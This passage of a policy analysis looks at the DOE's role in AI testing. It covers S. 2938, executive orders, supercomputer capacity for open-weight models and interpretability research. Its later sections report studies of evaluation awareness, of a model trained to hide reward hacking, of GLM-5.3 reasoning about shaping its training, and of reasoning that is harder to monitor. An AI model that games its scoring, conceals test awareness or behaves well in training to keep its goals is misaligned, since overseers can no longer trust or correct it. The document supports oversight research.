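Two Senate bills would have made DOE's role more permanent. The TEST AI Act, which Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced in 2023, would have had NIST and DOE cooperate on testbeds for trustworthy AI, using the national laboratories' facilities and expertise. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. The bill concerned measurement and testing, so interpretability methods might have been included if they had proved useful as tests.

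Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski wrote the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 to give legal authority to FASST, DOE's plan for powerful scientific models. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The $12 billion total was more than four times the planned cost of the National AI Research Resource. The bill also provided for at least eight AI research centres at the laboratories and a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks.

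An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. Most of the bill was about building AI for DOE's missions, so safety work would have competed for the money with data, computers and scientific models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No later bill that reached the Senate floor included anything comparable for AI safety at DOE.

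 The next serious attempt to involve DOE offered it legal power over companies and no money.

### S. 2938 and the power to demand weights

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to start an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and, if the secretary asked, supply materials the programme needed, such as code, training data and model weights.

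A company that refused could not release its model, either as a product or as a free download. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same figure that triggered reporting under Biden's order. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations *C* needed to train a language model at

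$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.1, the model in Lockwood's comparison with Frontier, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is a little under 40 percent of the threshold, so the bill would not cover Llama 3.1. If Lockwood is right that companies now gain more from cleverer training than from size, a fixed threshold will also miss some models that are more capable than older models above it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

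S. 2938 covers much more than weapons. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", which it defines as deceiving human designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's "true capabilities and objectives". Scheming is difficult to test for from the outside, for the same reason that a chat user cannot tell Model A from Model B in the forged-invoice example. DOE would have the weights, so its testers could examine the model's internals. But the bill orders testing without mentioning interpretability, and the energy secretary could comply using only "red teams", groups of testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

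The bill would do less for public research. The testing would be classified, and so would the independent assessments that DOE would arrange "to the extent feasible". Developers would receive a formal report on their own models, and Congress would receive a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates. The bill does not require DOE to publish its findings or admit university researchers who lack clearances. An interpretability team might get better access to closed models than any outsider has had, but be unable to share its findings with colleagues.

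The bill doesn't name the national laboratories, though it would be strange for DOE to run such a programme without them. It also authorises no funds. People who distrust government control of AI would worry more about another clause, which requires DOE to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

Nearly a year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that they had written to congressional leaders, citing recent incidents in which AI agents hacked public websites and systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover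 as a hoax.

### Where authority went in 2026

By then Trump had set up his own testing process, with other agencies in charge. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

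The three agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not specify whether "access" includes the weights. It bars using the arrangement as authority for compulsory licensing, so the order is nearly the opposite of S. 2938.

The order does not mention DOE or its laboratories. They could be included only among the "other agencies, as appropriate" with which the three leading agencies must coordinate. DOE would have a reasonable claim to be included, because it is responsible for the security of the energy sector and hackers attack power grids. But being consulted would be a much smaller role than the leading one Biden's memorandum gave it on nuclear risks.

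The omission may not mean much, because the order is about hacking, which is the NSA's speciality, and it neither withdraws DOE's nuclear role nor mentions interpretability. Outsiders also have little information about how the process works. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

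Members of Congress have proposed similar measures. One bill, described in 2026 by ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write government-wide guidance on protecting AI models and their weights. The center would consult experts, including the national laboratories. The *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a House bill that would require each very large developer to retain a government-licensed independent verifier to assess its handling of catastrophic risks. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million per day.

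*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, gives the laboratories a more prominent role. They would work with NIST and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

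This is partly modeled on DOE's own system for nuclear facilities, which sorts them into categories according to how far the harm from an accident could spread. DOE can begin by measuring how much of each radioactive material a building contains, and physicists know roughly what a given quantity can do. The analogy is imperfect because nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI model. Training operations are easy to count but a poor guide to danger, and a score on a misuse test can change when someone fine-tunes the model or finds a better way to question it. Interpretability research might eventually provide a better measure, which would be a good argument for including it in the laboratories' work, but that argument does not appear in the framework.

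Under the framework, federal examiners would work inside the AI companies, with full access to their facilities and models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. This would avoid moving valuable model weights to a government machine. But the laboratories' supercomputers would have no part in examining closed models, and outside scientists would have no more access to those models than they have now.

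## Calculations: whether the largest open-weight models fit on the machines

Most of the proposals assume that a laboratory computer could hold the models researchers want to study. Anyone can check this with published specifications and multiplication. The same arithmetic helps distinguish experiments that would need little computing power from those that would occupy a whole machine.

The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies. At 16 bits, a common format for language models, each parameter takes two bytes, so a trillion parameters take 2 terabytes (TB). Storing them at 8 or 4 bits takes half or a quarter as much memory, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat unless the developer trained the model to work at that precision.

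### Memory on four machines

A GPU works at full speed only on numbers in the high-bandwidth memory mounted beside it. Supercomputers group several GPUs into a node and connect the nodes with a network. GPUs within a node exchange data faster than GPUs in different nodes, so a researcher would prefer to fit the whole model on one node.

The specifications come from OLCF for Lux, LLNL for El Capitan, OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, and the *Aurora Machine Overview* from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF). All figures are in decimal units, and total memory is the number of nodes multiplied by the memory per node.

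| Machine | GPUs per node | Memory per GPU | GPU memory per node | Nodes | Total GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 8 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | over 500 | about 1,150 TB |
| Frontier | 8 | 64 GB | 0.51 TB | 9,856 | about 5,000 TB |
| Aurora | 6 | 137 GB | 0.82 TB | 10,624 | about 8,800 TB |
| El Capitan | 4 | 137 GB | 0.55 TB | 11,520 | about 6,300 TB |

Lux has the least total memory but the most per node, 4.5 times as much as Frontier. El Capitan's figure slightly overstates the memory available to its GPUs, because each of its chips combines a GPU with a CPU and the two share memory. Tuolumne, Livermore's large machine for unclassified work, has 1,152 nodes of the same design as El Capitan's and about 630 TB of memory in total.

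Lux is also the newest of the four, but it entered the November 2026 supercomputer ranking in only 14th place. The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, whereas much AI work can use 8-bit arithmetic. OLCF puts Lux's 8-bit peak at 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion operations a second.

### Two large open-weight models

In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in late October.

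Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its overall index of ability, the gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures what models can do, so an open-weight model could score close to a closed one and still have quite different faults.

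Both models are "mixtures of experts". In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters in every layer. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16, plus two shared experts that process every token. If *h* is the activation that enters such a layer, the experts' combined output is roughly

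$$y = \sum_{i \in T(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h) + S(h)$$

where *T*(*h*) is the set of 16 chosen experts, *E* is the output of each one, *g* is the weight that the router gives it, and *S* is the output of the shared experts. As a result, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, under 4 percent of the total. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion, or about 5 percent.

This saves a great deal of computing but hardly any memory, because the next token may need a different 16 experts. Suppose the router chose at random, which is a fair approximation, since developers train routers to spread the work. After *n* tokens, the chance that a particular expert had done nothing would be

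$$\left(1 - \frac{16}{896}\right)^n$$

About 17 percent of the experts in a layer are still unused after 100 tokens, and about 0.01 percent after 500, so a page of text uses nearly every expert in every layer.

Leaving the idle experts on disk would not work well either. The solid-state drives in a Frontier node read at most 5.5 GB a second. Kimi K3's active parameters take 52 GB at 4 bits, so reading an entirely new set for each token would take more than nine seconds. Some parameters are used for every token and could stay in memory, but the model would still be very slow.

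All the parameters must therefore be in GPU memory. The minimum number of nodes for each model is:

| Model and precision | Size of weights | Lux | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1.0 TB | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits | 2.0 TB | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 3 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

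Some of these node counts can hold a model's weights but leave too little memory to run it. Eleven Frontier nodes would have only about 30 GB to spare after loading Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits, and the model also needs memory for its activations and for cached data from the text it has already processed. A researcher could use 16 nodes for more room and still occupy less than 0.2 percent of Frontier.

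According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. A researcher who studies the 4-bit version on one Lux node is therefore studying largely the same model that users get.

### Running a trillion-parameter model

To estimate what actual research would require, suppose a model has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, like the earlier Moonshot model described in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Suppose also that it has 60 layers and that each activation is a list of 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K3.

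The weights take 1 TB at 8 bits or 2 TB at 16 bits, and a Lux node has 2.3 TB of memory. At 16 bits, that leaves 0.3 TB for everything else, which is enough for a moderate number of short texts. An experiment with very long texts might need a second node or 8-bit weights.

Now suppose a researcher wants to run a billion tokens of text through the model, about as much as several thousand books. Each active parameter costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the whole job takes

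$$2 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{9} = 6.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

A Lux node has a peak speed of 40 petaflops (40 million billion operations a second) with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers. Research code rarely gets close to the peak. If hers reaches 4 petaflops, a fifth of the 16-bit peak, the job will take 16,000 seconds on one node, or under four and a half hours. At a twentieth of that speed, it would take less than four days.

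Interventions take more compute because the researcher has to rerun the model after every change. Suppose she has 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and wants to find where the model stores a certain fact. She replaces the activation at one layer and one position, reruns the prompt, and repeats this for all 60 layers and all 500 positions. That makes 30,000 runs per prompt and 15 billion tokens in total, or about 67 node-hours on Lux at the same speed, where a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. Even this exhaustive search would occupy one node for less than three days, and a sensible researcher would start with a sample of positions.

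On Frontier, the model would need at least four nodes at 16 bits. The simplest way to divide it is by layers, with the first 15 on one node, the next 15 on another, and so on. Each node then passes only one activation per token to the next, which is 7,168 two-byte numbers, or about 14 kilobytes. A Frontier node can send 100 GB a second over the network, enough for nearly 7 million tokens, so the connections that worried Ball would not limit this kind of work.

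Frontier would be noticeably slower than Lux at experiments in which the model writes its own text. The model produces one token at a time and must read its active weights from memory for each. At 16 bits those weights take 64 GB. The eight GPUs in a Lux node can together read 64 TB a second, which allows at most 1,000 tokens a second in a single conversation. With the layers divided between Frontier nodes, only one node works on a given token at any moment, which lowers the limit to about 200 tokens a second. That is still faster than anyone can read, but it would be inconvenient for studying AI agents that write hundreds of thousands of tokens per task.

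### Storing activations

A researcher who wants to come back to the activations later has to save them. For a billion tokens, one layer takes

$$10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 14 TB, seven times as much as the model itself at 16 bits. All 60 layers would take about 860 TB.

Each Lux node has over 24 TB of its own flash storage, so one layer would fit on a single node. 860 TB would also take up only a small part of Orion, the disk system of more than 600 petabytes (600,000 TB) that Frontier and Lux share. But each project has tighter limits. By default, a Frontier project gets 50 TB in its shared working area, enough for three layers, and OLCF deletes files there after 90 days. Each project also gets 200 TB of slower archive storage, enough for 13 layers. A project that wanted to keep everything would need an exception.

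A team could also avoid storing all the activations, because running the model again over the billion tokens takes less than five node-hours. The team can compute the activations when it needs them, use them immediately and delete them. This works well for large experiments, but not if many teams want to analyse exactly the same data. In that case, a laboratory could store a standard collection for them to share.

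Long texts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Recording every activation from one text of that length would take about 1.3 TB of storage. A researcher studying how an agent's behaviour drifts over a long task would soon have to choose which layers and moments to record.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Suppose a team wants a sparse autoencoder that turns each activation into a list of a million entries, or "features". Its two matrices together have about

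$$2 \times 10^6 \times 7{,}168 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{10}$$

parameters, or 14 billion. The rule of thumb for training, six operations per parameter per token, gives

$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^9 \approx 9 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

for a billion tokens. This is a little more than it takes to run the language model over the same text. At 4 petaflops, one Lux node would need about six hours. An autoencoder for each of the 60 layers would take about 360 node-hours, and a team could feed all 60 from a single run of the model.

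The autoencoder also has to fit in memory while it trains. A common method of training takes 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the number that indicates which way to adjust it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that tiny adjustments do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which make the adjustments smoother

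For 14 billion parameters that comes to about 230 GB. This fits on one GPU in Lux but would take four in Frontier.

An autoencoder with a million features, trained on a billion tokens, is modest for a model this large. Rare subjects might appear too seldom in the text for it to learn separate features for them. Using 16 million features and 10 billion tokens would take 160 times as much computing, about 960 node-hours, and the autoencoder would need the memory of two Lux nodes. Forty nodes could finish in a day. Lux can therefore handle large autoencoders, as long as the team doesn't want a giant one for every layer of every model.

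### Retraining the model

To plant a hidden fault in a model, or to remove a safeguard, a researcher usually fine-tunes it. Adjusting every parameter of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB of memory under the 16-byte rule. Seven Lux nodes have 16.1 TB, which leaves almost nothing for the activations, so eight to ten nodes would be more realistic. The same job would take at least 32 nodes on Frontier, 20 on Aurora and 30 on El Capitan. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 45 TB, or at least 20 nodes on Lux.

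Computing time is less of a problem. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes three times as many operations as running the model over them, because training also requires a backward pass through the layers to compute the gradients. At a fifth of peak speed, the fine-tuning would take about 13 node-hours on Lux. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take minutes, and loading the weights might well take longer.

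Researchers often freeze a model's original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. This works well for making a model flatter its users, for example, but it might work less well for imitating a fault that a company introduced by accident, because that fault could be spread through all the weights. A host that offers only this method would restrict what people can study.

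### When the chips are not Nvidia's

All of these estimates assume that software written for Nvidia chips also works on the AMD and Intel chips in these machines. According to OLCF's guide to Frontier, AMD's programming system closely resembles Nvidia's, and developers can move their code with very minimal changes. Such minimal changes are plausible for a probe or a simple autoencoder, which consist of standard operations that AMD and Intel both support.

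Large new models are harder to run. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Moonshot's own variety of attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Somebody has to write a fast version of it for each type of chip. Without one, a team can usually write the same mathematics in slower, general-purpose code, and the earlier estimates allow for that.

The programs recommended for running Kimi K3 cause another problem, whichever chip is used. SemiAnalysis lists vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed. Such programs are built to answer many users quickly, and they often combine several steps into one, so some intermediate numbers never reach the memory where a researcher's code could copy them. An engineer has to separate the steps again, and fewer people have done this on AMD or Intel chips.

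In one common 16-bit format, Frontier's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, which can prevent a model from training properly, so OLCF recommends another format, BF16. But BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits. If a researcher changes one activation slightly and compares the outputs, rounding may hide the difference. She can do the sensitive parts of the calculation at 32 bits, but this takes more memory and time. Frontier also predates the 4-bit format of Kimi K3's weights, so its software would have to expand the weights as it used them.

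None of this rules out the work on any of the four machines. It mostly adds engineering time. A laboratory could do that engineering once for each new model and each type of machine, so university teams would not each have to do it alone.

### Training from scratch

Training a large model from the beginning is a different matter. A well-run training job might reach 40 percent of peak speed, which on all of Lux at 8 bits is 8 exaflops. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in S. 2938, would then take

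$$\frac{10^{26}}{8 \times 10^{18}} = 1.25 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 145 days. On 500 nodes that is 1.74 million node-hours. OLCF counts on 3.5 million a year from Lux, so this one run would use up as much as the Genesis Mission's entire half. It might also not get the whole machine at once, because OLCF sets some nodes aside for services that run permanently. A run of 10^27 operations would take about four years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date.

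However, models well below the threshold can still be large. The Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the usual rule gives

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, and Lux could in theory do that in a little over four days. Because only the active parameters count, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters takes less than a tenth of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3.1, which has fewer than half as many.

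Four days is surely too optimistic. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Lux has about as many GPUs, of the same generation and with similar peak speed. If Mistral had used as much text as the Kimi Team, the formula would give a training time of less than a week. Mistral may have used far more text or run at a much lower speed, and it also spent time on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

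Even so, Mistral's run is the best evidence that a machine of Lux's size can produce a leading open-weight model. If Mistral's chips had run at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak for the whole two months, they would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold in S. 2938. But Mistral also had its own data and a science team that had grown to roughly 300 people, and Lux alone would not give Oak Ridge either of those. Developers also need computing beyond the final run, because they try out many smaller versions first.

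Frontier is a less promising place to train. AMD rates each of Frontier's 39,424 graphics modules at about 380 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 15 exaflops altogether. That is close to the combined peak of the 16,384 Nvidia chips on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, about 16 exaflops. But Lockwood's estimate that the same job would take three to six months on Frontier implies that the machine would reach only 16 to 32 percent of its peak. If he is right, Frontier is limited by its connections and software rather than by its peak arithmetic speed.

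### Industry's machines and DOE's planned ones

Companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train a model, but outsiders estimate that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Lux would need two years to perform that many. xAI said it used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, 50 times as many as Lux has. Most were an older type with a peak of about 2 petaflops each at 8 bits, so the cluster was only about 20 times as fast. The leading companies have since built larger clusters.

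DOE plans to catch up somewhat at Argonne with two new machines. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. DOE expected delivery of Equinox in 2026.

The advertised speed of these machines needs some care. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives up to 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for the pair. Divided by 110,000 GPUs, this is 20 petaflops each, four times the 8-bit peak of a GPU in Lux. Nvidia reaches such figures by counting 4-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips zeros, and most training can use neither. About 5 petaflops per GPU is a fairer number to set beside Lux, and at 40 percent of peak speed it gives these training times:

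| Training run | Lux (20 exaflops) | Equinox (about 50) | Solstice (about 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 3 × 10^24 | 4 days | 2 days | 4 hours |
| Threshold in S. 2938, 10^26 | 145 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 2 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 4 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |

Real runs would take longer, perhaps several times longer if they resemble Mistral's, but the differences between the columns are large enough that the comparison would still hold. Of the three machines, only Solstice could train a model on the scale of the largest company models in a reasonable time. By these figures, it would be slightly faster than xAI's cluster was in mid-2025.

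Whether DOE will get it, and when, is uncertain. In July 2026, Argonne was still asking companies for ideas about a 100,000-GPU facility, and it expected private investors to pay for much of it (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). Investors paying that much will want a large share of the machine's time. Oak Ridge's next large system, Discovery, is due in 2028. OLCF has named the AMD chip it will use, the MI430X, but its promise of "significantly greater performance than Frontier" is too vague for this kind of calculation.

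### Which kinds of hosting fit

Running open-weight models for study fits easily. Suppose a laboratory gave ten outside teams a permanent copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro each, at 16 bits, on three Lux nodes per team. Over a year they would use

$$10 \times 3 \times 8{,}760 \approx 263{,}000 \text{ node-hours}$$

or 7.5 percent of what Lux offers. The same ten teams with Mistral Large 4 would need one node each, or 2.5 percent. On Frontier, ten copies of the Kimi model with 16 nodes apiece would take up less than 2 percent of the machine. The teams could also share copies, since nobody runs experiments all day and night. These percentages are small enough that lack of capacity would be a poor excuse for refusing, although other scientists also want the time and can make the same argument.

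The machines could also train models for study, provided the models are much smaller than the leading ones. Training an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, which 50 Lux nodes could do in two and a half days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. For under 60,000 node-hours, a team could train 20 versions that differ only in their data and find out which data causes a given fault. Such an experiment would reveal less about abilities that appear only in much larger models. To study those, a laboratory would probably do better to fine-tune an existing model than to train a large one from scratch.

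Developers of closed models keep the sizes private, but the machines have a lot of memory to spare. A model with 10 trillion parameters, ten times the size of Mistral Large 4, would take 20 TB at 16 bits and fit on nine Lux nodes or 40 Frontier nodes. Filling all of Lux would take more than 500 trillion parameters. Chip compatibility would be the harder technical problem, because some companies run their models on chips that none of these machines have, such as Google's own processors. A laboratory would then need the company's engineers as well as its weights, or would have to buy the same chips.

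## Experiments: what studies of large open-weight models have needed and found

Researchers already study open-weight models without DOE's help. Several detailed studies from 2026 use models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest of these models takes 70 GB, about a quarter of the memory of one GPU in Lux. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters as that model. A supercomputer is therefore worth using only if researchers need the bigger models or want to run compute-intensive experiments on the smaller ones.

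### Reading single neurons

The layers of a language model contain units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number, and adds the result to the activation.

In 2023, neurons looked like a poor starting point for interpreting a network. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small model for how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. Researchers at OpenAI could make sense of about 1.7 percent of neurons. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

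In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles." Roughly 90 percent of these poles had one main function, another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Goodfire found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

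The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in Cammarata's essay first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats such growth as a branch of the original job, but a stricter judge might count two jobs and report a lower figure. Cammarata also explicitly presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a compatible result by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the activation as well as what triggers it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about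 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

Mixtures of experts raise a further question, because one might expect each expert to specialise in a subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this on six models with up to 35 billion parameters. They scored each neuron's importance for a subject as

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t a_t)^2}$$

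where *a* is the neuron's activity at token *t*, *p* is the weight that the router gives its expert, and *w* is the list of numbers that the neuron adds. They then took the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, and samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24 percent. Chance would give about 6 percent. Subjects do have their own neurons, but these are spread over experts that also handle other subjects.

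This experiment used only nine groups of 128 documents, so repeating it on a trillion-parameter model would require little beyond the memory to load the model.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap went beyond explaining neurons and tested whether they could be used for safety tasks. Neurons identified harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

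Their most useful finding for DOE concerns "unlearning", which means training to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A tester who only asks questions could pass such a model as safe, and someone with the weights might later recover the knowledge. A laboratory ordered to test for misuse would therefore have a good reason to examine the model's internals, even without instructions to do interpretability research.

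### Translating activations into text

A newer method asks a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic. It works like this:

1. Researchers record an activation *h* at one layer of the target model.
2. A copy of the model, the "verbalizer", receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
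3. A second copy, cut off after that layer, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the reconstruction gets closer to *h*.

The description has to carry information about the activation, or the second copy could not rebuild it. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the quality of the result is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

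Guessing the average every time would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

The main stage of training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. A university with a small cluster of these chips could run this training. The finished tool is slow to use because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a researcher studying a long agent task has to choose which moments to examine.

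Their main results come from Anthropic's closed models. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations and looked for signs that the model represented the situation as a test. As a control, they checked 50 transcripts of real coding work and found such signs in two, or 4 percent. The rate was above 5 percent in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. As with Models A and B, the transcripts alone would not have revealed the difference, this time in a model that people use.

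In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and conceal this. With the text descriptions, the auditor could identify the root cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help it.

The descriptions are sometimes false. For a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may still do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, converted the edited description back into an activation, and added it to the model. The rhyme changed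 as intended about half the time.

They released the code and trained versions for several open models, which an outside team could build on. A trillion-parameter model would still need much more memory. Training two copies, one cut off at two-thirds of its depth, would take about 27 TB by the 16-byte rule, or at least 12 Lux nodes. Computation would grow much less than memory if the model, like Kimi K2, used only 32 billion parameters per token, since Gemma uses 27 billion.

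### What GLM-5.3 wrote about its own training

Some safety findings about large open-weight models have been made without access to activations. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) is one example. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, a former nonprofit, now a company, that tests models for deception.

Researchers reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests noticed that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later.

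Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training and so keep those goals. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developer.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI had posted the model's weights on Hugging Face as *GLM-5.3* weeks before the study appeared. But the finding rests on the model's written reasoning, which a researcher can also get from a paid service that displays it. A supercomputer would be useful for the next step, using the model's activations to check whether the same considerations are present when the model doesn't write them down, and whether removing them changes what it does.

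That step may soon matter more. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If open-weight models change in the same way, outsiders will be able to learn less and less from their transcripts.

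### Do the findings apply to closed models?

These findings may not carry over to the most powerful models, which are closed and may work differently inside from Qwen or GLM. This objection is much weaker for the methods.

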